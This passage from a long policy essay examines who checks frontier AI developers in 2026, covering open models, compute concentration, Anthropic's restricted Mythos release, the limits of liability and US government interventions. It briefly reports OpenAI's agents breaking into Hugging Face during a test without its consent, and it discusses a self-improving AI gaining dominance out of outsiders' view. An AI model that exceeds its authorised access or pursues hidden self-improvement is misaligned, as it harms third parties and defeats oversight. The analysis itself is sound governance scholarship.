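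Some of these figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which would explain at least part of the difference. The leading labs also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind what those labs use internally than any of these comparisons can show.

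Even so, AI capability spreads quickly. A developer that holds back a dangerous model gives defenders perhaps half a year of extra time. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to have reached the same conclusion. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their June 2026 call to action as an admission that nobody can now confine AI hacking skills to well-meaning users.

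The leading companies would still keep their lead, though. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Someone who relies on open models will have roughly what the leading companies sold a few months ago. That is plenty for writing contracts or finding bugs, but it could be useless when success depends on having the newest model, such as in a race to find a security flaw first.

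Open models also depend on companies choosing to publish them. Meta had paused its open-weight releases before August 2026 and could pause them again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the recipe for the training data, so users can run and alter the models but can't rebuild them. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A company or a government could therefore cut off the supply of new open models, but neither could take back those already published.

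This permanence is the main attraction for decentralists. A future president who wanted every chatbot to avoid certain subjects could pressure OpenAI or Google, but could not change the models already on people's own machines.

### Who owns the computers

People can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, but running a large model takes expensive hardware, and a few firms own most of it. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

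In the lawyer example, two sides with the same model are still unequal if one has more computing power. One side might be able to afford to run a thousand copies for a week, searching old cases and testing arguments, while the other gets an hour on the free tier. Zuckerberg proposes free versions for billions of people and an auction for anyone who wants more. *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, an analysis from Serious Insights, responds that an auction measures ability to pay, so a big law firm could run a better agent than the person it faces in court.

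Hardware is less of an obstacle for people willing to use a slightly older model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Decentralists can fairly say that this gives ordinary people considerable independence, but it doesn't let them train a new frontier model, which takes computing power that few companies can afford.

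Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that warnings about concentration are not enough and suggests a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share enough computing power to work at the frontier. Whoever paid for the computers, whether a government or a wealthy donor, would gain influence over the commons. Even so, it would add another holder of AI capacity with different motives from the existing companies, which is what decentralists want.

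### Attack and defence in computer security

Zuckerberg's best example of widely shared capability is open-source software. Because anyone can read the code, more people find its flaws, and he thinks widely available AI will help people find flaws in every system. He cites Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which used open models to fix its weaknesses after OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test.

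Epoch AI's list of findings includes an experiment from October 2026 that points the other way. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users, which can show attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

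The experiment doesn't prove that attackers will win. Developers can ship repairs sooner after publishing them and use the same model to find flaws first, which is the kind of work Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But attackers need only one weakness and defenders must cover all of them, so the advantage goes to whoever adapts faster, and hospitals and water companies are often slow to update their software. Zuckerberg himself is sure that defenders will win only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants developers to commit engineers to help the government protect critical systems.

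Open models also tend to have weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on hacking and biology tasks with both good and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Better training would help only up to a point because, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights.

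### A biological weapon

Suppose an open-weight model could guide someone with little training through making a contagious pathogen. Millions of people might have a copy, and only one would need to use it that way. The others couldn't restrain that person the way one litigant restrains another, because they wouldn't know who it was. Their own copies wouldn't stop them from catching the disease either. They would need early detection, clean indoor air, and a vaccine already manufactured and delivered.

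Zuckerberg approaches biological risk with what he calls "additional humility". Bad actors have been able to make harmful substances for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because cybercrime is more profitable. He would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but few people had the skills during that time, which may be one reason misuse was rare. Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would deal with a harm that people can't correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is even stronger for open weights, since a change of strategy wouldn't affect copies already in circulation.

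Controls on materials give decentralists a better answer. Zuckerberg would limit the production and distribution of dangerous substances, which he expects to be easier than limiting knowledge, and would have regulators approve treatments faster. Stopping an attack at these later stages also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. But only a government can license laboratories, inspect them and prosecute people who break the rules, and its officials would need to know what people can learn from models to decide which materials to watch. So in biology the decentralist policy still needs a capable state, even if that state regulates laboratories and not models.

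Timing is the bigger problem. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, sewage tests detect new viruses early, most buildings filter their air, and instructions for making a vaccine appear within weeks. These defences could work, but cities would need years to install them, and open models catch up with closed ones in months. If a closed model acquired the dangerous skill next year, open models would probably have it long before most buildings had air filters.

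Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from AI safety researchers, who told him there might not be time to build the defences. His first proposal is legal liability, mainly for users but also for companies that offer or develop AI. He would even consider holding the owners of hacked equipment liable for what an AI does with it, to give everyone a reason to secure their machines.

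If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. He considers both measures temporary, because he expects laptops to be able to do what a supercomputer does today in about five years. Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of decentralization, yet he would accept a central off switch in an emergency, designed so that no single government controls it.

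### Whether your agent checks its maker

Zuckerberg's examples are mostly conflicts between private individuals, but the relevant conflict for private power is between a customer and Meta. Zuckerberg plans to give everyone a personal agent that knows their health, finances and relationships and acts for them all day. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, agrees with the aim. But he describes an arrangement where the agents run on Meta's computers under Meta's licences as "home ownership in a company town" (quoted in Shimabukuro, 2026), because he thinks Meta would be giving people access while keeping the power itself.

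The agent might do a good job of helping you complain to a regulator about Meta or move all your records to a competitor. But Meta decides how the agent is trained, when it is updated and what it costs, and you would find it hard to tell if its advice about complaining or switching had become slightly less helpful. Meta's current policies also let it train its AI on nearly every conversation people have with it, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, although the company has added an incognito mode.

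Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode in which even Meta could not read users' messages, and he wants agents to follow the user's values rather than the company's. Privacy would remove one of Meta's advantages, but the company could still change the agent or withdraw it. Serious Insights asks for the right to leave, so that people could take what the agent has learned about them to another provider. That would help if there were several good providers to choose from.

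An open-weight model on a person's own computer is a much better check. Its developer can't alter it remotely, read what the person types or cut off their access. The personal assistant in Buterin's 2042 story works this way. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Buterin also thinks any serious project should plan how to keep power from concentrating within it, as well as how to make money. Meta has partly done this by letting its board approve the safety criteria for releases, though Zuckerberg still controls the company.

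### Rivals as a safety system

Critics of the decentralist position doubt that competition alone makes competitors keep one another safe. Serious Insights points out that the checks and balances Zuckerberg admires in democracies exist because people wrote constitutions, set up courts and gave them powers. Without such rules, rivals may collude or become careless as they race each other. Even the lawyer example depends on a judge whom neither side employs and both must obey.

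Newton makes the point with *House of the Dragon*, a television series in which one family rules by owning nearly all the dragons. The family's rule is brutal but mostly peaceful. When the family splits and both sides have dragons, they fight a ruinous civil war.

Decentralists answer that any single institution powerful enough to keep everyone safe would be a danger. Buterin recalls that during the Covid pandemic the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and that governments may have funded the research that caused the outbreak. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any AI safety law, though he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster. These are good reasons not to trust one institution with that much power, but few advocates of oversight want anything like that. The reasons apply less to a court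 or a testing office, which other institutions can overrule.

Self-improving AI is a harder problem for this argument, and Zuckerberg admits that it could produce the single dominant superintelligence he fears. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't let its system use a substantial share of its computing power to do so will fall behind. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it had 1% of the world's AI computing power and nobody else's system improved, it could do slightly more than all the others combined. Stead and Hobbs also list sudden self-improvement in one lab as a route to extreme concentration.

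He suggests that one solution is for several labs to reach self-improvement at about the same time. That may happen, since labs copy one another within months, but a three-month lag would matter far more if the leader were improving faster every week.

Zuckerberg also wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build so much computing power that they can devote most of it to people's own goals. But a lab could undermine that promise by reserving nine-tenths of its computers for customers and letting an AI improve itself on the rest. If the AI became 100 times as efficient and the lab didn't share the improvement, that last tenth would do about eleven times as much as the customers' share. Nobody outside the lab would know, and no one would have the authority to make it keep its promise. Zuckerberg says that labs should watch such systems closely and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour,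 but that would be difficult for companies in what he describes as perhaps the most competitive industry in history.

### What Zuckerberg would give the government

Zuckerberg warns about centralisation, but he still wants the government to know a great deal about AI. He wants leading developers to lend it engineers and give it checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials could find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public got the model. He opposes a fixed review period because he thinks even a month's delay to American releases could put the country's lead at risk.

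Zuckerberg would therefore build up state AI capacity while denying the government legal authority to delay a release. Britain already has something close to this, though Zuckerberg also wants the government to use the early models as well as review them. The libertarian premises give less reason to oppose this than any other form of government involvement. But he doesn't say which agencies would get the models, and a model that helps one office repair a power grid could help another break into a journalist's phone. He relies on private agents to protect people from government tyranny. Serious Insights would add clear legal limits, and it doubts that most governments could assess the models well.

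As in Britain, the developer would decide whether to go ahead if officials found something alarming in a checkpoint. Zuckerberg accepts that a lab with a long lead might sensibly take more time. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, went further and called on the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

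The disagreement matters most for the open models that decentralists value. A government that discovers a danger in a closed model after release can still press the company to restrict it, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June, but it has to act before release if the model's weights are open.

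## Whether private developers' power is unchecked

Libertarians and decentralists would both let the company that trained a model decide whether to release it. Crews fears officials more than executives, and Zuckerberg thinks even a month's delay does too much harm. Critics reply that this lets a few executives decide matters that affect everyone, and that hardly anyone outside the company can stop them.

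The decisions private developers make include what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, according to the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). Kim's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (2026) compares AI with the internet to explain how companies gained so much of this power. The US Defense Department started the internet, federal agencies defined its protocols and universities built it. When private firms arrived in the 1990s, officials still understood the foundations. In AI, companies saw the commercial value early and already had the data, talent and computers. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. Kim thinks governments have lost track of where the technology is going and lost influence over it.

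Some conservatives agree that inaction has drawbacks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that when government does nothing, it accepts whatever structure emerges, as it did with social media.

This reply holds only if a company's power over outsiders should worry a free society and the existing limits on that power are weak. The second condition is worth checking, because Chesterman also points out that states keep formidable powers over markets and firms.

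### Power that nobody uses

Hayek judged power by what an official can do to you. The philosopher Philip Pettit also asks whether anyone can stop the official from doing it. Pettit belongs to a school called neorepublicanism, which draws on ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. Its central idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains, is that you are unfree if someone can interfere with your choices at will, even if they never do. For example, an enslaved person is unfree even if their master is too kind or lazy to interfere.

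Pettit uses the Roman terms imperium for domination by the state and dominium for domination by private parties. People are not free if the government stays out of their lives but leaves them dominated by private parties.

On this view, Anthropic's power may still be a problem even though the company was cautious with Mythos, because it could have chosen otherwise and the people at risk had no say. Just Security described the public as relieved "rather than protected".

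The idea of domination needs limits, or it implies that everyone dominates everyone else. A classroom of students could drive out their professor if they all decided to, yet few people would call the professor dominated. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". Pettit and Christian List answer that a group dominates only if it is organised well enough to form intentions and act on them. A company with a chief executive easily meets that condition. On this view, an AI race among several companies cannot itself dominate anyone, although some other theorists think that social systems can.

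If criminals use a developer's model to attack a hospital's network, it is less clear that the developer interferes with the hospital. The criminals interfere, while the developer exposes the hospital to danger, much as a factory that pollutes a river endangers people living downstream. The hospital has a serious complaint about risk, but domination better describes the case in which the developer withholds the model. The hospital's managers then know that a tool could find the security flaws in their network, and they have to hope the developer will let them use it.

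### Hale on property

The law helps the developer withhold the model. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, disputed the belief that a government leaves people alone when it only protects property. To protect an owner, the government forces everyone else to keep off the property, including people who would use no violence to take it. Because the owner can lift that duty or keep it in place, he can set terms. A customer pays five cents for legal permission to eat a bag of peanuts. A worker with no land or money takes a job on the employer's terms because the law forbids him to eat other people's food.

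Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos partly because anyone who copied the weights without permission would be breaking the law. Even a government that declines to oversee AI enforces developers' control over their models.

Hale did not think this made property wrong. He insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and he thought nearly all incomes depended on some kind of coercion. That weakens his argument as a complaint against AI companies in particular. In Bleeding Heart Libertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?*, a present-day libertarian objects that, by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces a dying patient. If coercion is everywhere, calling an arrangement coercive does not help show whether it deserves criticism.

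The same libertarian also rejects the usual libertarian view that voluntary exchange is never coercive. That view can't explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly. He would accept that markets coerce and ask how much it matters, which depends on what alternatives people have, whether their vital interests are safe and how widely power is spread. A competitive market with a decent safety net usually does well on these measures, while a company town does badly.

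Most people who use chatbots have several good alternatives, but in April 2026 an organisation that needed a model with Mythos's hacking skills had only one company to ask.

### Whether customers can leave

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson disputes, in the case of employers, the long-standing libertarian reply to complaints about private power, which is that people can leave a company. She calls a government private when it can give you orders and punish you for disobeying without owing you an explanation. She thinks most American workplaces fit this definition. Managers can change the rules without notice, and workers can neither elect nor remove them. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors into its workers' homes and paid its $5 daily wage only to workers who kept their homes clean and lived in ways the company approved of.

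Anderson compares quitting a job to emigrating, and says most workers who quit can only move to another workplace run the same way. An essay on the website Portside quotes her as saying that economists who treat the right to quit as proof of freedom might as well deny that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

Anderson's argument is stronger against employers than against AI developers. Changing jobs can leave a family without income or health insurance, while cancelling a chatbot subscription takes minutes. A business that has built its products around one model would find it harder to leave, but still could. The libertarian answer is therefore a good one for most customers. It again fails for people who were never customers, and Anderson's definition doesn't cover them either, since nobody at the developer gives them orders.

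Anderson's account of regulation is more useful here. She points out that defenders of private property already reject the view, held by some American conservatives, that citizens lose whatever liberty the government takes. An owner's right to a field removes everyone else's liberty to use it, but these defenders think the loss worthwhile because secure property makes people better off. A rule that limits a private ruler can likewise leave the people under that ruler freer overall.

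### How a protection firm becomes a state

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a private firm could become a state without anyone planning it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines people without a government who pay firms to protect them. The value of that protection depends on how strong a firm is compared with the others, so customers gradually move to the strongest until one firm dominates the territory.

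The dominant firm then stops outsiders from using methods it considers unreliable to enforce their rights against its clients. The Libertarianism.org entry *Minimal State* explains that the firm now has final authority over the use of force but protects only its own customers, which Nozick calls an ultraminimal state. He thinks the firm owes protection to the people it has stopped from defending themselves, and it becomes a minimal state once it provides this. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he had to show that each step was morally legitimate because he was answering anarchists who thought no state could be.

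Like the protection sold by Nozick's firm, a model that is good at hacking is worth most to people whose opponents have nothing as good, and the firm that owns the best one can choose whom to protect. But Anthropic commands no force, and it did not stop anyone from defending their own network or building a rival model. Nozick's firm owes outsiders something only because it has stopped them from protecting themselves. His theory therefore gives a hospital no claim to Mythos, though it does show that a libertarian can't assume private power will never become like a state's.

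Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a similar worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, citing the East India Company as a business that grew powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. From 1765 the Company collected taxes in Bengal, and it kept its own army. Parliament passed its first serious law to control the Company in 1773, after a famine in Bengal had killed millions and the Company had asked the government for a loan.

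Crews could reply that the Company owed its trading monopoly to a royal charter, which supports his view that governments create coercive monopolies. But no charter had given it the power to tax, which came mainly from winning battles. Amodei concludes that people can't safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both.

### Who decided about Mythos

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version of the Mythos model on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at the company. After tests showed how well the model could hack, Anthropic decided on the restricted release it announced on 7 April.

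According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's written safety policy did not require the restriction. Its executives had written that policy and could have released the model generally without violating it. Anthropic took into account results from outside testers, including government organisations, but the testers had no vote on the release.

The US had no law designed to stop a model release, and the EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules until August. The US government did have older powers, which it used against two later Anthropic models in June. It also had influence. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials told Anthropic in April that they disagreed with a plan to give roughly 120 organisations in total access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company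 added about 150 more on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the government. The White House may have delayed the expansion and affected who was included, but the programme still grew larger than the plan it had opposed.

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Nine were American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and the others were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The company later acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, and it added more in the June expansion, eight weeks after the launch.

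Foreign governments had to ask Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. Britain was soon running its own tests, while European authorities could see almost nothing of the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that European Commission officials were due in San Francisco at the end of May to request access.

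Anthropic can defend these choices. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation maintain software that hospitals and water companies use, so a fix by one of them protects many others. Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Each additional user also made a leak more likely, and Just Security mentions reports in April that unauthorised users had already accessed the model. But anyone who thought hospitals should have had access first had nowhere to appeal.

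### Competition

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That competition limits its power to refuse customers. A water company that it turned down in April 2026 could probably find another supplier by the following spring, and if the price was too high, it could wait for a rival to undercut Anthropic. Friedman and Hayek relied on competition as a check on private power, and in AI it works fairly quickly.

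Competition does much less to stop a dangerous release. A developer that holds a model back gives up sales while its rivals catch up, so competition makes caution more expensive. Anthropic warned in the same announcement that some of those rivals might release models without safeguards against misuse. If ten companies can build a dangerous model and nine keep it private, the tenth can still release it.

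### What a lawsuit can recover

Crews would leave the harm that developers cause to ordinary negligence law. Dean Ball shares many of his instincts and opposes almost all AI regulation, but in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* he makes an exception for catastrophic risks, which he argues liability can't deal with. In his example, someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball values Anthropic at $800 billion. Its owners can lose only what they have invested, so they bear at most 16% of the harm (800 ÷ 5,000), and other people bear the rest.

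The gap affects decisions before anything goes wrong. If delaying a release for some months of extra testing would cut the chance of this disaster by one percentage point, the delay would be worth 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, to society, but at most 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion, to the owners. If the delay cost $20 billion in lost sales, owners who cared only about money would refuse it, although society would gain $30 billion overall.

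The 16% is also an upper limit. It assumes that victims can prove which model the attackers used, that a court holds the developer liable for what criminals did, and that the company's full value is still available to pay them. After a disaster on that scale, the company's shares would probably fall long before any judgment. Smaller developers have even less to lose. One worth $5 billion would bear 0.1% of the damage, and some of the companies that publish open weights are much smaller than Anthropic.

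Liability can work much better when the damage is less than the company's value. California's SB 53 counts $1 billion of damage from one incident as a catastrophe, and a developer worth $800 billion could pay that in full. If it expected to lose in court, it would have good reason to spend money on preventing such an incident. Executives also care about more than their shares, since they have reputations and live in the same world as everyone else. Ball's example shows where financial incentives fail, and executives' consciences may partly make up for that.

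### Insurers and investors

A reader commenting on Ball's essay argued that the market disciplines developers even without a disaster, because a company that investors and insurers consider safe should pay less for capital and insurance. This is plausible for ordinary accidents, where insurers can learn from many claims, but less so for a catastrophe that has never happened. An insurer's loss also stops at the policy limit, so it has little reason to care whether the damage is $50 billion or $5 trillion. When private insurers would not fully cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited operators' liability and committed public money to cover the rest.

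Investors who hold only the developer's shares face the same 16% limit. A pension fund that also owns banks, hospitals and power companies would lose money on those too, so it has more reason to want caution, but it would need inside knowledge of an unreleased model to act in time. Investors mostly react to what they can see. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that a set of Anthropic tools for sales and finance triggered a trillion-dollar sell-off in software shares in February 2026. The sellers expected software companies to lose customers.

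### Staff who refuse or speak out

Hale noticed that workers limit an owner's power because they can withhold their labour. AI developers depend on a few researchers whom rivals would readily hire, and those researchers know what a model can do before the public does. They could in principle stop a release by refusing to work on it.

Employees used that power most clearly at OpenAI in November 2023, to protect the chief executive. The company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. The employees had more power than the board that was supposed to oversee the company, and they used it to remove that oversight.

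Individuals who object have fewer options. An employee who resigns loses influence over later decisions and often can't legally reveal the company's secrets. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and put their vested shares at risk if they refused. It dropped the terms after Vox reported on them in May 2024. SB 53 now protects certain employees from losing their jobs for warning officials of a catastrophic danger, but those officials still can't block a release.

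Staff may also lose some of this leverage as AI improves, because a walkout does less harm to a company whose models do more of the work. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Mike Magee on The Health Care Blog, Amodei wrote that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code.

### Boards and trusts

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in limiting its own executives. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of independent trustees whose job is to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

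Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares in the company, could restrain a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model for profit, because they can replace directors who allow it. But they do not approve individual models. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a company officer makes the final judgment about how a new model affects the company's risk assessment.

Outsiders can hold the company to that policy only by criticising it. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses the company of missing its commitment to publish a discussion of risk when it publicly deploys a much more capable model. Anthropic published one with the April announcement, but the post argues that launch partners had access well before then, and that the company drew an unprincipled line between that access and the deployment it announced. The dispute is about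 what "public" means, and no court or regulator will decide it, since the policy is voluntary.

Anthropic had also rewritten the policy in February, two months before Mythos. Amodei defends this kind of flexibility, saying the company has found that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the effort to things that matter little while leaving out the worst risks. He may be right, but a rule that the company can change whenever it proves inconvenient is a weak limit on it.

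Meta's board, which approves the company's safety criteria, is less independent. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors, so although they can advise him and perhaps embarrass him, they can't resist him for long.

Amodei doesn't think such structures are enough. He wants the government to be able to block a model that outside testing finds unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. His company may benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, but executives seldom ask the government to take the power to block their own products, and he is well placed to know how much his trustees can do.

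### State laws and the Hugging Face break-in

The disclosure laws in California and New York have some effect before harm occurs, because a developer must write a safety plan in order to publish it. The same is true of SB 315, an Illinois measure that Amodei says Anthropic supported. But the largest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 1/800,000 of the value of a company worth $800 billion.

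Disclosure laws also depend on what companies know and choose to put in a report. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests also requiring developers to register each frontier model with the government and describe its training, tests and known risks in confidence. Businesses could buy only registered models, so the government could quickly cut a dangerous model off from commercial customers by suspending its registration. The United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices, but has no such system specifically for AI.

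After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, outsiders were able to investigate the incident and sue the company. In August METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of how the agents had behaved and why. METR could hardly have studied the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's records, so this kind of outside inquiry needs the company's cooperation. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

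METR's investigation took about a month and the lawsuit about four months. Both may make developers more careful with the next test. A court could also order OpenAI to pay or to change its practices, which would give California's lawyers more power over the company than the state's disclosure law does. Neither METR nor the state could have prevented the test, and Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, had not agreed to take part.

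### Which checks act in time

The people best placed to prevent a dangerous release work for the developer or sit on its board. Researchers can refuse to cooperate and directors can dismiss an executive, but OpenAI's staff reversed such a dismissal in 2023, and Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's board. Outside the company, rivals limit how long it can refuse access or overcharge, and state laws require it to explain its plans. The White House can object and the Commerce Department can try to use export controls, but no law specifically gives anyone outside the company the power to stop an American release in advance.

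Courts, penalties and independent investigators act mainly after harm has occurred, but they also influence earlier decisions when a company expects to be caught and can afford to pay. Those conditions hold for much ordinary misconduct, so developers' treatment of their customers is not unchecked. Their power is much closer to unchecked when a release could cause more damage than the company is worth, because the owners' losses are limited to the company's value. If the model's weights are open, even a successful lawsuit would leave it in circulation.

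The critics are therefore right that declining to build oversight leaves the most dangerous decisions largely with developers. They still have to show that officials would make those decisions better, and the best evidence for that is how the US government used the powers it already had.

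## How the US government acted in 2026 without an oversight law

Congress passed no law in 2026 that gave any office authority over frontier models, but this did not leave companies to decide alone what to release and to whom. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and officials got OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. By December the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked developers to stop a line of research.

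### Cowen's and Ball's warnings

Tyler Cowen made a one-paragraph argument for expecting this in *A simple model of AI governance*, posted on Marginal Revolution in March. He trusted private companies with strong AI more than the government, whichever party held office. But he thought a federal government that felt it had no control would "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wanted officials to have lasting ways to interfere, which should improve safety somewhat and give the government some control, and a feeling of control, without giving it too much.

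In Cowen's model, a modest amount of oversight protects the companies, because officials who already have a say have less reason to seize more power. The libertarian argument, by contrast, is that a small oversight office is the beginning of a large one.

In May, Dean Ball quoted Cowen with approval and explained why the lunge would come. He argued that a model that can break into banks and power plants is a potential weapon, and that no security agency will ignore it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball feared that the agencies would then try to keep such models for themselves and whomever they thought worthy. Many libertarians had responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist. Ball thought this would gain them a little time at best, and that they would lose the chance to help write limits on what the state may do.

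The events of June can count as evidence that Cowen's and Ball's forecasts came true. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic can't, because it had begun before Cowen posted, and Ball cites it as an example.

### A contract dispute at the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

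On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. No American company had received the label before.

Hegseth was using the government's power as a buyer, which does not depend on any AI law. He relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on the first, finding that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" after it criticised the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label under the second statute by two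 votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling was still in effect and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

Congress passed the second statute in 2018 to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. It describes the risk with verbs such as "sabotage", "deny" and "manipulate", which Anthropic argued describe hostile actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, reports that the two judges in the majority disagreed. They held that "manipulate" can mean merely to control something skilfully, so a company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought this reading made any contractor a risk if it openly enforces a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

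In 2026, officials used a law against sabotage, which Congress had passed eight years earlier, to punish a San Francisco company over the terms of a contract. No other episode that year better supports the libertarian premise that powers pass to successors with other aims. But leaving CAISI, the government's testing office, with little money and no power did not prevent this, and giving it more money would not have prevented it either.

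Anthropic's terms restricted what the military could do with its model, and the Pentagon escaped the restriction by dropping the company. On 5 June, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### From a voluntary review to an export ban

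Trump's advisers spent May working on an executive order that would ask developers to show their models to the government before release. He postponed signing it, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. Industry leaders objected to the draft's 90-day review, and the version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. It also barred officials from using it to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

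On 8 June, a Just Security article argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. Four days later, the Commerce Department tried to use an existing statute.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the letter in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, had been on general sale for three days. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

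On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

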